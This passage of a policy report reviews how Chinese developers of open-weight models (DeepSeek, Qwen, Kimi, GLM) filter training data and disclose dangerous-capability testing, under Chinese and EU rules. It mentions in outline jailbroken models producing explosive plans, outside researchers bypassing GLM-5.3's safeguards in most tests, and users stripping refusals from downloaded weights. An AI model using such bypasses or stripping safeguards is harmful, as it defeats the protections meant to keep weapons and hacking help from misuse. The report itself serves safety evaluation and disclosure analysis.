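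The current version is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Its preface is mostly about newer dangers, such as automated cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and a long appendix covers AI agents. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice, presents it as an update of the earlier risk categories and countermeasures, prepared under the CAC's guidance.

Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework isn't mandatory, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. The interviewer added that version 3.0 sets red lines for downloading and using open-source models. Such rules would apply at least partly to the people who run a model, and foreign users have little reason to follow them.

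### What companies file and what they publish

A company that has to file its service submits a safety assessment report. Under TC260's 2024 document, the company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else. The assessor marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, and attaches evidence. For an in-house assessment, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment and for its legal side must sign the report. Article 19 of the Interim Measures also obliges providers to explain the sources, scale and types of their training data when regulators ask.

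Companies must disclose far less to the public than to regulators. A company must tell users who the service is meant for, what it is for and what its limits are. It must also summarise its models and algorithms and explain what personal information it collects. These disclosures need not cover the training data or the filter. The CAC publishes the names of services that have completed the filing, but not their assessment reports.

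There are two small exceptions. The 2024 document recommends but does not require a public summary of the parts of the training data that raise intellectual property issues. GB/T 45652 tells developers to record and publish when they did each earlier round of fine-tuning and what it changed, but its inspection procedure checks only that the records exist.

All four developers have openly offered chatbots or other AI services to the Chinese public for years, so they have probably completed the filing. Outsiders cannot check whether their training data meets the standards. A company that follows GB/T 45652 should have a source label for every document and a record of what its filter removed, which is part of what a useful public disclosure would need. However, these records would describe the removal of banned content and might include nothing about biology.

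### Whether publishing weights triggers the duties

Publishing weights alone probably doesn't make a developer a provider under GB/T 45654, which defines a provider as someone who offers a generative AI service through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc." A file on Hugging Face is neither a chatbot nor an API. The "etc." could let officials apply the definition more broadly, but the Interim Measures also exclude companies that develop AI without offering a service to the public in mainland China.

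The gap matters less in practice because companies often release the same model that they serve. If a company removes a banned essay from the training data for its Chinese chatbot, the weights that a user downloads in Brazil were also trained without it. A model released only as weights, with no hosted service in China, could still fall outside the rules.

The 2024 document gives developers another reason to file. It requires companies that build public services in China on another developer's foundation model to use one that has been filed, so an unfiled model would have few commercial users there.

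Chinese regulators have addressed models that run outside the company's servers, but only where the company keeps some control. GB/T 45654 says that the provider of a model that runs on a user's device, such as a phone, must install a security module that checks outputs against a keyword list, keep logs, and push updates and security fixes when the device goes online. A developer can't do any of this for copies of its weights that anonymous users have downloaded.

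A court might still hold a developer liable if its open model contributed to harm. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that China's Supreme People's Court has adopted a fault-based approach to generative AI software, under which a provider is liable for harm only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care that developers and providers owe. A judge could use the national standards to assess reasonable care, which would favour a developer that had filtered out everything on the list, even if it had kept all of its virology data.

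### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act covers companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they have their headquarters. The Act's recitals name direct download as one way to place a model on the market, so a company can be covered just by publishing weights. The Chinese definition of a provider does not expressly mention direct download.

Article 53 mainly requires the developer to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy on EU copyright law, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content. In the European Commission's template for the summary, the developer lists the main data sources and describes in general terms how it removed content that is illegal under EU law. Like the Chinese list, this description covers illegal material, not scientific knowledge that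 someone could misuse.

Developers who release models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties but still need the copyright policy and the public summary. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), an early version of the EU's guide to compliance, divides the duties in the same way. Its transparency chapter exempts open-source models unless they carry systemic risk, its copyright chapter applies to all developers, and its safety chapters apply only to models with systemic risk.

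The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per active parameter per token. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 104 billion active parameters, so it would reach the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens:

10^25 / (6 × 104 × 10^9) ≈ 1.6 × 10^13.

Leading developers commonly train on that much text, so the largest Chinese open models are likely to lose the exemption. Qwen4-35B-A3B, with about 3 billion active parameters, would lose it only if trained on more than 500 trillion tokens, so it almost certainly remains exempt.

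A developer whose model carries systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and reduce any risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The final code of practice lists CBRN weapons among the risks to examine. It largely lets developers choose their own safeguards, which could include data filtering.

It is unclear whether the four Chinese developers have complied with these duties. No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories to the final code in August 2025, but signing is voluntary, and a developer can comply by other means. DeepSeek may be moving toward compliance. According to ChinaTechNews, its December policy is titled "DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary", which uses the Act's term "systemic risk". The dangers the policy covers also closely match the list in the EU code, so DeepSeek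 probably had European regulators at least partly in mind. However, a risk policy doesn't replace a summary of training content.

### Chinese policy on open weights in late 2026

Beijing officially supports open models and has not settled how far to restrict them. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with observers who took this as a final decision in favour of open weights. The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 plan, before today's language models existed, and in the same speech Xi called for security, controllability and better safeguards against loss of control.

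Webster sees several reasons for Beijing to keep AI models open. Open models have put Chinese technology into products around the world, which may win goodwill and bring business to Chinese cloud companies. They help start-ups attract investors and talent. Chinese companies are short of advanced chips and struggle to serve many users while training their next models, so it helps when others run the models on their own hardware. Cheap open models also put pressure on American rivals' prices.

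Webster doubts that political control would trigger a crackdown, because the state already watches the platforms where people could organise, the models come with some political discipline in their weights, and the best ones can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Webster finds a cyber threat to Chinese interests a more plausible trigger. The government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and since it didn't, it evidently considered the risk acceptable.

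Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that Beijing may decide that models with serious cyber and biosecurity risks are too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". In *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a Tsinghua University report, Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe advanced AI as a driver of progress that could also amplify risks if terrorists and international criminal groups use it. They look for ways to limit this misuse within countries and through international cooperation.

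In October, China proposed new export controls on AI, and many foreign users feared losing access to Chinese models. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear that it could cut off the supply, without actually doing so. Such controls could serve national advantage as much as safety, and they wouldn't necessarily target the models with the most knowledge about weapons.

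Companies have also begun to restrict releases themselves. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, praises delayed releases of weights as a sign of responsibility. One of its examples is the start-up MiniMax, which restricted some capabilities in the public version of its M4 model and plans to offer them separately to a small number of approved research institutions in China. MiniMax described dangers related to breaking encryption and hacking, and found them serious enough to strengthen its own systems.

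## What DeepSeek, Qwen and others say about filtering

In their technical reports, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team mostly describe filtering for quality. DeepSeek removes templated web pages and poor machine translations, Moonshot checks its text for correctness, and the Qwen team uses its own models to remove low-quality documents. The Qwen team also labelled text for "safety" before training Qwen3 but does not define the term. None of the three mentions biological or chemical weapons when describing the pretraining data for DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Kimi K2, Qwen2 or Qwen3.

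### Filters for quality

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models, Flash and Pro, which DeepSeek trained on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. The only web-data filter it describes removes "batched auto-generated and templated content", which would include thousands of shopping pages that differ only in the product name. DeepSeek uses this filter to avoid model collapse, the decline in quality that can occur when models learn from other models' output. Otherwise DeepSeek "largely" kept the preprocessing from an earlier model, V3. If that preprocessing included a safety filter, DeepSeek could still be using it without mentioning it in the newer report.

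DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that for its next model it also removed text written by weaker models and low-quality machine translation. It considers such text hidden duplication, because the text mostly restates existing information, and warns that training on it for a long time may do harm. This filter would remove a clumsy machine translation of a dangerous protocol but keep the original.

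DeepSeek also asked more subject experts to help define good data, but did not say which subjects. Expert judgement is one of the harder things to obtain for a hazardous-knowledge filter, so DeepSeek may already have some of what it would need to build one.

Moonshot's description in *Kimi K2* (2025) is shorter. The company trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and "knowledge", with "rigorous correctness and quality validation" for each. It does not say what failed validation or how much text it discarded. Most of the processing followed the methods of an older model, Kimi K1.5, so K2's report also leaves some details to an earlier document. The description mentions harmful content only once, when it lists "unintended toxicity" among the unsolved problems of training on model-written text.

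Moonshot has changed its training data since then. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduced joint pretraining on text and images. In the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot says that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 because of changes to the model's design and "refined training and data recipes". The abstract does not mention filtering, but an abstract has little room for such detail.

*Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives unusually clear figures on a filtering threshold, although the threshold was for quality rather than hazardous content. The Qwen team used simple rules and models, including Qwen models, to remove low-quality text, which left 7 trillion tokens. Relaxing the threshold left 12 trillion, but a model trained on the larger set did not perform significantly better, so the team used the smaller set for all but the smallest Qwen2 model. That model,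 with half a billion parameters, was trained on the larger set, including about 5 trillion tokens that had failed the stricter threshold.

The same design could test hazardous-knowledge filtering by comparing models trained on data filtered at two different thresholds. The Qwen team would have had to add questions on weapons-related science to learn how a stricter filter affected that knowledge. Yang and colleagues do mention safety in post-training, for which they generated examples on safety, code, mathematics and role-play. Such examples change how a model answers but don't remove anything from its pretraining data.

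### How dangerous text can survive a quality pipeline

Several of the data-processing steps that developers report using to help models learn more could preserve or even multiply hazardous text. For V4, DeepSeek prioritized long documents such as scientific papers and technical reports. A filter for dangerous biology would have to examine such documents, so prioritizing them increases the amount of text to check.

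Larger models also retain more of their training data. DeepSeek describes a single training corpus for V4-Flash and V4-Pro, but Pro has more than five times as many parameters. On a test of short factual questions, Flash's base model scored 30.1% and Pro's scored 55.2%. The test covers general facts, not weapons, but the gap suggests that a larger model is more likely to retain a rare fact left in the data.

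*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages. The Qwen team used one of its models to extract text from a large number of PDF-like documents and another to clean it up, which added trillions of tokens. This process might repair a badly scanned copy of a dangerous protocol that an ordinary quality filter would probably reject, making it usable for training.

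Qwen2.5 models, from the previous generation, also generated trillions of tokens of training material for Qwen3, including textbooks and answers to questions, in dozens of subject areas. If those models had learned sensitive biology, the textbooks could have included some of it, even if a filter had removed every web page on the subject. A hazardous-knowledge filter would therefore need to check generated text as well as collected text.

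Moonshot had a language model rewrite factual documents for K2 in different styles and from different perspectives. The model worked through long documents in pieces, and Moonshot then checked that each new version kept the meaning of the original. The company tested the method on an early version of K2:

| Training text | Number of passes | Score on short factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
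| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.94% |

The model therefore learned more facts from varied wording than from repetition. In the final training data, Moonshot rewrote each large collection at most twice. If a hazardous document was among the factual texts, rewriting would have helped the model learn that too. A developer can avoid this by filtering before rewriting. A filter that runs only afterwards has to catch every version, and a keyword list may miss the new wording.

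DeepSeek's handling of images may leave another gap in its filtering. For V4.1-Flash, it prepared text-only data and mixed text-and-image data separately, then combined everything that had passed either process. A document that failed a text filter could therefore still enter the training data through the text-and-image process, which draws heavily on web pages and PDFs. If a document appeared in both collections, DeepSeek used the version with images. By DeepSeek's figures, about an eighth of the 45 trillion tokens came from the mixed collection.

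When preparing image data, DeepSeek scored documents for quality and turned parts of the rejected ones into image-text pairs. This makes sense for a badly written page with a good captioned diagram, but it would be a mistake if the page had been rejected because the diagram showed something dangerous. A safety filter would have to run on the combined collection of kept and reused material, or at least ensure that nothing it removed could return.

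Models also learn from text added during post-training. For V4, DeepSeek trained specialist models and then used distillation to combine their skills in one model. The Qwen team trained its smaller Qwen3 models by distillation from the largest ones, and found that this worked much better than reinforcement learning and took less computing power. The smaller models can therefore pick up knowledge from a larger model even if the developer removed that knowledge from their own pretraining data.

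### The "safety" labels in Qwen3

The Qwen team built a system for labelling training text in many languages and reports using it to label over 30 trillion tokens for features "such as educational value, fields, domains, and safety". The team says the labels "support more effective data filtering and combination", but says nothing else about safety in its description of the pretraining data.

This brief account shows that the team could label text for some kind of safety before training, at nearly the scale of the whole training collection. The team also labelled text by subject, so it could probably have found and counted its virology papers. The list of labels begins with "such as", so the team may have used other, unnamed labels, possibly including one for hazardous knowledge.

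How the team used the safety labels is less clear. "Filtering" implies removing text, while "combination" means choosing how much of each kind to use. The team tested different mixtures on small models and used the results to choose data for the large ones, down to individual pieces of text. It may have removed text with a poor safety label, used it less often, or kept it because removing it did not improve the results.

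The tests used on those small models would also matter. The Qwen team's tests of its finished base models included graduate-level science questions. If the team tested the small models similarly, more advanced biology in their training data would have raised their scores, with no penalty for the dangerous parts.

It is also unclear which text the labels covered. Qwen3's pretraining began with over 30 trillion tokens of general text. The team then added about 5 trillion tokens with a larger share of science, code and reasoning, followed by hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents. If the labels covered only the general text, they missed the part richest in science. They may instead have covered a larger pool from which the team chose all its data.

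Chinese rules on training data give Alibaba a strong reason to label banned content, so the "safety" label probably covers at least that. It could also cover abusive language or dangerous science. For example, a detailed paper on how a virus spreads between mammals would score highly for educational value. If "safety" covers only banned or abusive content, the paper would also count as safe, and both labels would be reasons to keep it. If "safety" includes hazardous knowledge, the two labels conflict, and whether the paper is kept depends on which label the team prioritised.

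The Qwen team does not define its safety labels, report their accuracy, give a threshold for removing text, or state how much text it removed for safety reasons. The Qwen3 report is therefore not evidence that Alibaba filtered out weapons-relevant knowledge, or that it did not.

A label for hazardous knowledge would probably have added little to the cost of training. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Suppose the labelling model had 0.6 billion parameters, like the smallest Qwen3 model. Labelling 30 trillion tokens would then take

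2 × (0.6 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^22 operations.

The largest Qwen3 model has 22 billion active parameters. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training it on 36 trillion tokens took about

6 × (22 × 10^9) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 4.8 × 10^24 operations.

Labelling would therefore have added less than 1% to the compute needed to train this one model. An 8-billion-parameter labelling model would have added about 10%, but several Qwen3 models shared the same data, and the team was already labelling the text for other purposes.

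Alibaba could use its existing labels to publish a table of token counts by subject and safety label, before and after filtering. Readers would still need to know what "safety" meant, but the table would not reveal any dangerous text.

### Qwen3Guard and its definition of safety

The Qwen team gave a much fuller definition of safety later in 2025, when it released a set of moderation models. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes models that classify users' requests and AI answers as safe, unsafe or controversial. One version judges a complete request or answer. Another checks an answer token by token as the main model generates it, so a host can stop the answer partway through. Both are free to download.

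The models look for nine kinds of problem:

- violence, including instructions for making, obtaining or using weapons;
- non-violent crime, such as hacking and drug production;
- sexual content;
- disclosure of personal information;
- suicide and self-harm;
- unethical acts, such as discrimination and harassment;
- falsehoods about politically sensitive topics;
- copyright violation;
- jailbreak attempts, in users' requests only.

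Qwen3Guard has no separate category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A request for help with one would presumably count as violence, along with requests about guns and knives. The violence category also covers depictions of violence, so a user can't tell from the category whether Qwen3Guard has flagged a question about nerve agents or a gory short story.

The team trained the models on over 1.19 million examples from people and other AI models. To produce varied requests about explosives, it prompted a model to include words such as "TNT" and "black powder". It also paired dangerous requests with harmless ones in the same form, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that Qwen3Guard would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of danger.

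Unsafe answers were harder to get because models with safety training rarely wrote them, so the team used base models, including Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen2.5's pretraining had therefore produced a model that could write text its own developer considered unsafe. This does not show that the model knew how to make a biological weapon, since many unsafe answers, such as insults or threats, need no specialist knowledge. But outsiders can also start with a model that has not yet had its main safety training, because Alibaba published the base models of Qwen2 and Moonshot published K2's.

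The Qwen team built Qwen3Guard from finished Qwen3 models, so it could not have used Qwen3Guard to filter Qwen3's pretraining data. The team could have used it to filter data for later models, but describes two other uses. As a model-level safeguard, Qwen3Guard scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to answer more safely. It can also serve as a system-level safeguard that stops unsafe answers as a hosted model writes them. Neither use removes knowledge from a model. An earlier classifier with similar categories may have produced the "safety" labels for Qwen3, but that is a guess.

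If a developer applied Qwen3Guard's categories to pretraining text, they would work in nearly the opposite way to a hazardous-knowledge filter. Qwen3Guard might flag a violent news report but would probably pass a virology textbook, because the textbook does not give instructions for an attack.

In the team's own tests, Qwen3Guard's scores depended heavily on how "unsafe" was defined. Users can choose strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or loose mode, which treats it as safe. The team tested both modes on seven collections of English requests and reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The largest version of Qwen3Guard scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on a collection called Aegis, but 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on another called ToxicChat. The people who made the two collections had evidently drawn the line between safe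 and unsafe in different places.

The team's reported overall average of 90.0 uses the better mode's score on each collection. Either mode alone averages about 86. The Qwen team criticises other moderation models for their "divergent safety policies", which make labels hard to compare. The safety label in its own Qwen3 report is also hard to compare because the report doesn't define it.

A good score on moderation tests is also weak evidence that a classifier would filter pretraining data well. Suppose half the examples in a test are unsafe and a classifier has 90% precision and recall. It then wrongly flags 10% of the safe examples. If it wrongly flagged the same share of safe text in Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, almost all of which are harmless, it would remove roughly 3.6 trillion tokens by mistake.

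### Comparison with gpt-oss

OpenAI's statement about its open-weight gpt-oss models is a useful comparison. OpenAI gives few figures, but it does say that its pretraining filter focused particularly on hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

The table compares this statement with the Chinese developers' descriptions of their pretraining data. "Not reported" means the description does not mention the item. The developer may still have done it or written about it elsewhere.

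| Model | What the developer filtered for | Filtering of weapons-relevant knowledge | Published figures on filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 (Yang and colleagues) | Low quality | Not reported | 7 trillion tokens left with a strict quality threshold, 12 trillion with a looser one |
| Kimi K2 (*Kimi K2*) | Errors and low quality | Not reported | Not reported |
| Qwen3 (*Qwen3 Technical Report*) | Not specified; labels include educational value and an undefined "safety" | Not reported | Over 30 trillion tokens labelled; amount removed not reported |
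| DeepSeek-V4 (*DeepSeek-V4*) | Auto-generated and templated web pages | Not reported | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*) | Text from weaker models, poor translations, low-quality or mismatched images and text | Not reported | Not reported |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Harmful content | Yes, especially biosecurity | Amount of hazardous text removed and error rates not reported |

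The Chinese reports are often detailed about other parts of training. DeepSeek gives the learning rate for V4.1-Flash at each stage, and Moonshot explains exactly how it kept K2's training stable. Both companies evidently wrote for engineers who want to build better models and have little use for a list of biology papers removed from the data. The reports also lack detail about quality filtering. Apart from Qwen2's two totals, none of the Chinese developers' descriptions in the table gives the amount of text removed.

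### More specific statements about hacking

Moonshot and Alibaba have disclosed more about hacking. Moonshot announced data cuts for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba reportedly made them for Qwen4-Max. These cuts are hazardous-knowledge filtering, since the companies removed material on a subject because of the harm it could cause. Both statements date from autumn 2026, more than a year after the Qwen3 report.

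Alibaba distinguished between attack and defence. A biology filter would need a similar distinction, for example between a method for making a virus more transmissible and a method for detecting it.

Alibaba's reported safety training for CBRN risks does not rule out data filtering for those risks as well. But Qwen4-Max is not an open-weight model, and the same measures may not apply to Alibaba's smaller open models.

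Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to harden the finished model against misuse for hacking, which is different from filtering hazardous data out before training.

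## What developers disclose about dangerous-capability testing

Risk disclosure means telling the public what harm a model could do. In a full disclosure, the developer reports whether it tested for dangerous capabilities, how it ran the tests, what it found, and what it decided as a result. Chinese developers have published some results on refusals and, since August 2026, on hacking. None of their results described below measures how much a model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

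A capability test measures what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, while a refusal test measures how often it refuses. For an open-weight model, the capability result stays relevant longer because users can remove the refusals.

### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is a standard for what developers should report when they test a model's chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups and draws on input from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

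| Group | Criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and type of attacker the test concerns, the scores that would show the capability is present or absent, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who set the marking criteria and checked them, and how people or software graded the answers |
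| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods used to draw out the model's best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion about risk, what would prove it wrong, a forecast for the near future, the time allowed between results and release, and any disagreements |

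Some criteria are alternatives, such as the three that apply only if people grade the answers and the three that apply only if a model does. A reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. Only information in the report itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for details it leaves to the original paper about a test.

Readers need score thresholds to interpret a model's test results. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The developer decides beforehand that a lower score from the model would be strong evidence that it can't give expert laboratory advice. A higher score would only call for more testing, since multiple-choice questions are much easier than real laboratory work. A reader who knew only that the model scored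 55% couldn't tell whether that was reassuring.

The criterion on active safeguards is especially relevant to open weights. Some companies have reported results only for models with safeguards in place, which understates how dangerous the models would be after a jailbreak. A developer that plans to publish weights should at least test the model without the filters that run on its own servers.

STREAM lets developers black out the name of a pathogen in a sample question. They can also give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which confirms in the report that it has seen them.

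STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it perfectly and get full marks. The first version also covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It doesn't fully cover uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help and so test more directly whether a model could help someone cause harm.

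### Safety results in the Chinese reports

DeepSeek made its most substantial safety disclosure for a single model, R1, eight months after releasing it. It published R1's weights in January 2025 with a paper almost entirely about reasoning. That September, *Nature* published a revised version with safety material that DeepSeek had added during peer review. DeepSeek reported results on public and in-house sets of safety questions, in several languages and under jailbreak attacks. It rated the safety of the model alone as moderate, comparable with OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and rated it higher when a separate risk control system screened the conversation.

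The R1 paper warns that a jailbroken R1 can produce dangerous content such as plans for making explosives, that better reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that further training by users could undo the model's protections. But the tests mainly measure whether R1 gives unsafe answers and don't establish how much it knows about pathogens. The better of the two ratings also depends on a system that isn't part of the weights. These results appeared too late to affect the decision to release R1.

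Alibaba's 2024 Qwen2 report includes a short safety test on illegal acts, fraud, pornography and privacy, in which the largest chat model gave harmful answers about as often as GPT-4. The Qwen3 report, published a year later, gives scores for mathematics, code, tool use and instruction following, but none for safety.

Moonshot went further with Kimi K2 in 2025. It used Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, to attack K2 and several other open models with harmful requests, including some about chemical and biological weapons. For each combination of topic and attack method, Moonshot generated three prompts, or six where the tool worked in both English and Chinese. It published pass rates for broad categories, with weapons counted under crime alongside copyright violations and illegal drugs. Readers can't work out the score for biological weapons from these rates, and so few prompts would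 give only a very rough score anyway. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot tested the models' answers rather than their knowledge.

The British and American governments tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Government testing can make up for some gaps in a company's own disclosure, but UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the two governments' testing bodies, focused on cyber capabilities and left open what the model can do in biology.

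Z.ai disclosed less about GLM-5.2, whose weights it published on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lists the American agency's findings alongside any results Z.ai reported in each area. On general ability, Z.ai had placed the model roughly between two of Anthropic's Claude models in coding. CAISI recorded that Z.ai had reported no benchmark results for hacking, AI agents' resistance to hijacking, or safeguards.

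That record doesn't prove that Z.ai ran no tests. The *South China Morning Post* reported in September 2025, citing a person familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had evaluated its models internally for "frontier risks" such as self-replication and offensive hacking. DeepSeek did not publish the results. Internal tests may well have improved a company's decisions, but outsiders have little reason to rely on results they can't see. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market.

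Governments don't always meet the STREAM standard either. CAISI says its hacking-refusal test has 30 requests, but it describes its biology-refusal test only as a private set of "select sensitive biological queries" and doesn't say how many there are. It does explain that the biology test measures whether the model complies and in how much detail, not whether the answers are correct, so readers know what the result can't show.

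### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai disclosed much more about its next model. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it held back the weights for about two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its gains, including those in hacking, came from post-training. Z.ai expanded the range of simulated workspaces in which the model attempted tasks and earned rewards, some of them for finding security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai wanted the model to become better at finding flaws but did not intend so large a gain in exploiting them. In the model card published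 with the weights, Z.ai calls the result an "emergent" capability that developed faster than it expected. That term somewhat understates the role of training, since Z.ai had trained the model on closely related tasks.

The card gives these scores, with Anthropic's Fable 5 for comparison:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a known bug in real software | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
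| ExploitBench | Build attacks on flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym | Develop working attacks; tasks solved in 2 hours / 6 hours, out of 869 | 29 / 39 | 105 / 130 | 181 / 247 |

STREAM's first version covers chemistry and biology, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking. Applied that way, STREAM would rate the card well for describing how Z.ai ran the tests. The card gives the number of tasks, the software that connected the model to its tools, the settings and the time limits. It also explains precautions against cheating, such as removing the project history from the CyberGym tasks and limiting access to a short list of websites.

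These details let readers find weaknesses in the comparison. On ExploitGym, Z.ai adjusted the time limits for each model's output speed, using 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 could therefore write almost three times as much in the same two hours, so some of its lead over K3, which solved 36 tasks, probably comes from speed. But GLM-5.3 also beat K3 by 54.4% to 32.2% on ExploitBench, which limited models to 300 rounds of interaction regardless of speed.

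The card would lose points elsewhere. It has no error margins, and the CyberGym and ExploitGym scores come from single runs. It compares GLM-5.3 with other models but not with human hackers, and doesn't state whether any safeguards were active. It also omits the difficulty level for CyberGym, which can greatly affect scores. In *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks*, the technology company noze (2026) notes that one older model's success rate rose from 3.45% to 17.12% when testers gave it more information about each bug. Most importantly, Z.ai set no public limit on how much hacking ability a released model may have.

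Z.ai's announcement acknowledged "clear dual-use risks" (Knight, 2026, *The Powerful Chinese AI Model Experts Warned About Is Here*, *Wired*) and promised that selected security partners would first evaluate the model in controlled settings. Both the company's own account and Baptista and Chen's article described three layers of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai planned to offer the most sensitive functions only to verified users.

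Of these protections, only the refusal training is part of the weights, and verified access does little when people can download the model anonymously. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai admitted it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

Apart from any changes to the model, the delay gave defenders a head start. Z.ai launched a service that scans code for flaws and offered to audit selected open-source projects. It also opened a public register of security flaws, which listed 2,436 findings by 18 August, 1,097 of them critical or high in severity. Only 53 were public, and the rest remained under embargo while developers worked on them. Noze points out that the findings came from several organisations, with the security company Clouditera alone submitting 56%, so the total doesn't measure what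 GLM-5.3 found by itself. Two weeks is also a short time to fix hundreds of serious flaws.

It is less clear how strictly Z.ai limited access during those weeks. Knight described a limited release to trusted partners, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists prices for subscribers and for use through Z.ai's API. Both can be true if paying customers used a hosted version with safeguards and partners tested something less restricted. The same article, written while the main model's weights were still pending, reports that Z.ai had already published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters. It gives no hacking scores for Flash, so it's hard to judge whether that release undermined the purpose of the delay.

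Z.ai published the main weights on 28 August. Cornelißen reports that they were no longer under the permissive MIT licence used for GLM-5.2. The hacking scores on the model card match those Z.ai announced two weeks earlier, so either the hardening left these abilities intact or Z.ai didn't repeat the tests on the final version. Either would fit a review that focused on refusals, and neither is evidence that Z.ai removed hacking skill from the model, as Moonshot partly did with Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn. Z.ai doesn't say on the card what the security assessments found, what the partners recommended, or what result would have led it to keep the weights private.

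*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) soon reported that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers have an interest in this finding because they work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells models with tighter restrictions. However, anyone with the weights can check the result.

The reasons Z.ai gave in August for the delay concerned hacking, and the model card has no results on biological or chemical weapons. There was also some reason to examine biology, because a month earlier CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models it tested. GLM-5.3 started from the same base model, so it could draw on whatever biology GLM-5.2 had learned in pretraining. Z.ai may have tested GLM-5.3 on biology privately, but if it did, the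 public doesn't know the method, the result or its effect on the decision.

The episode still shows that a Chinese developer can publish detailed results on a dangerous capability, change its release schedule in response, and keep its commercial momentum. Z.ai planned a similar sequence for GLM-5.4 in November.

### Promises to test and disclose

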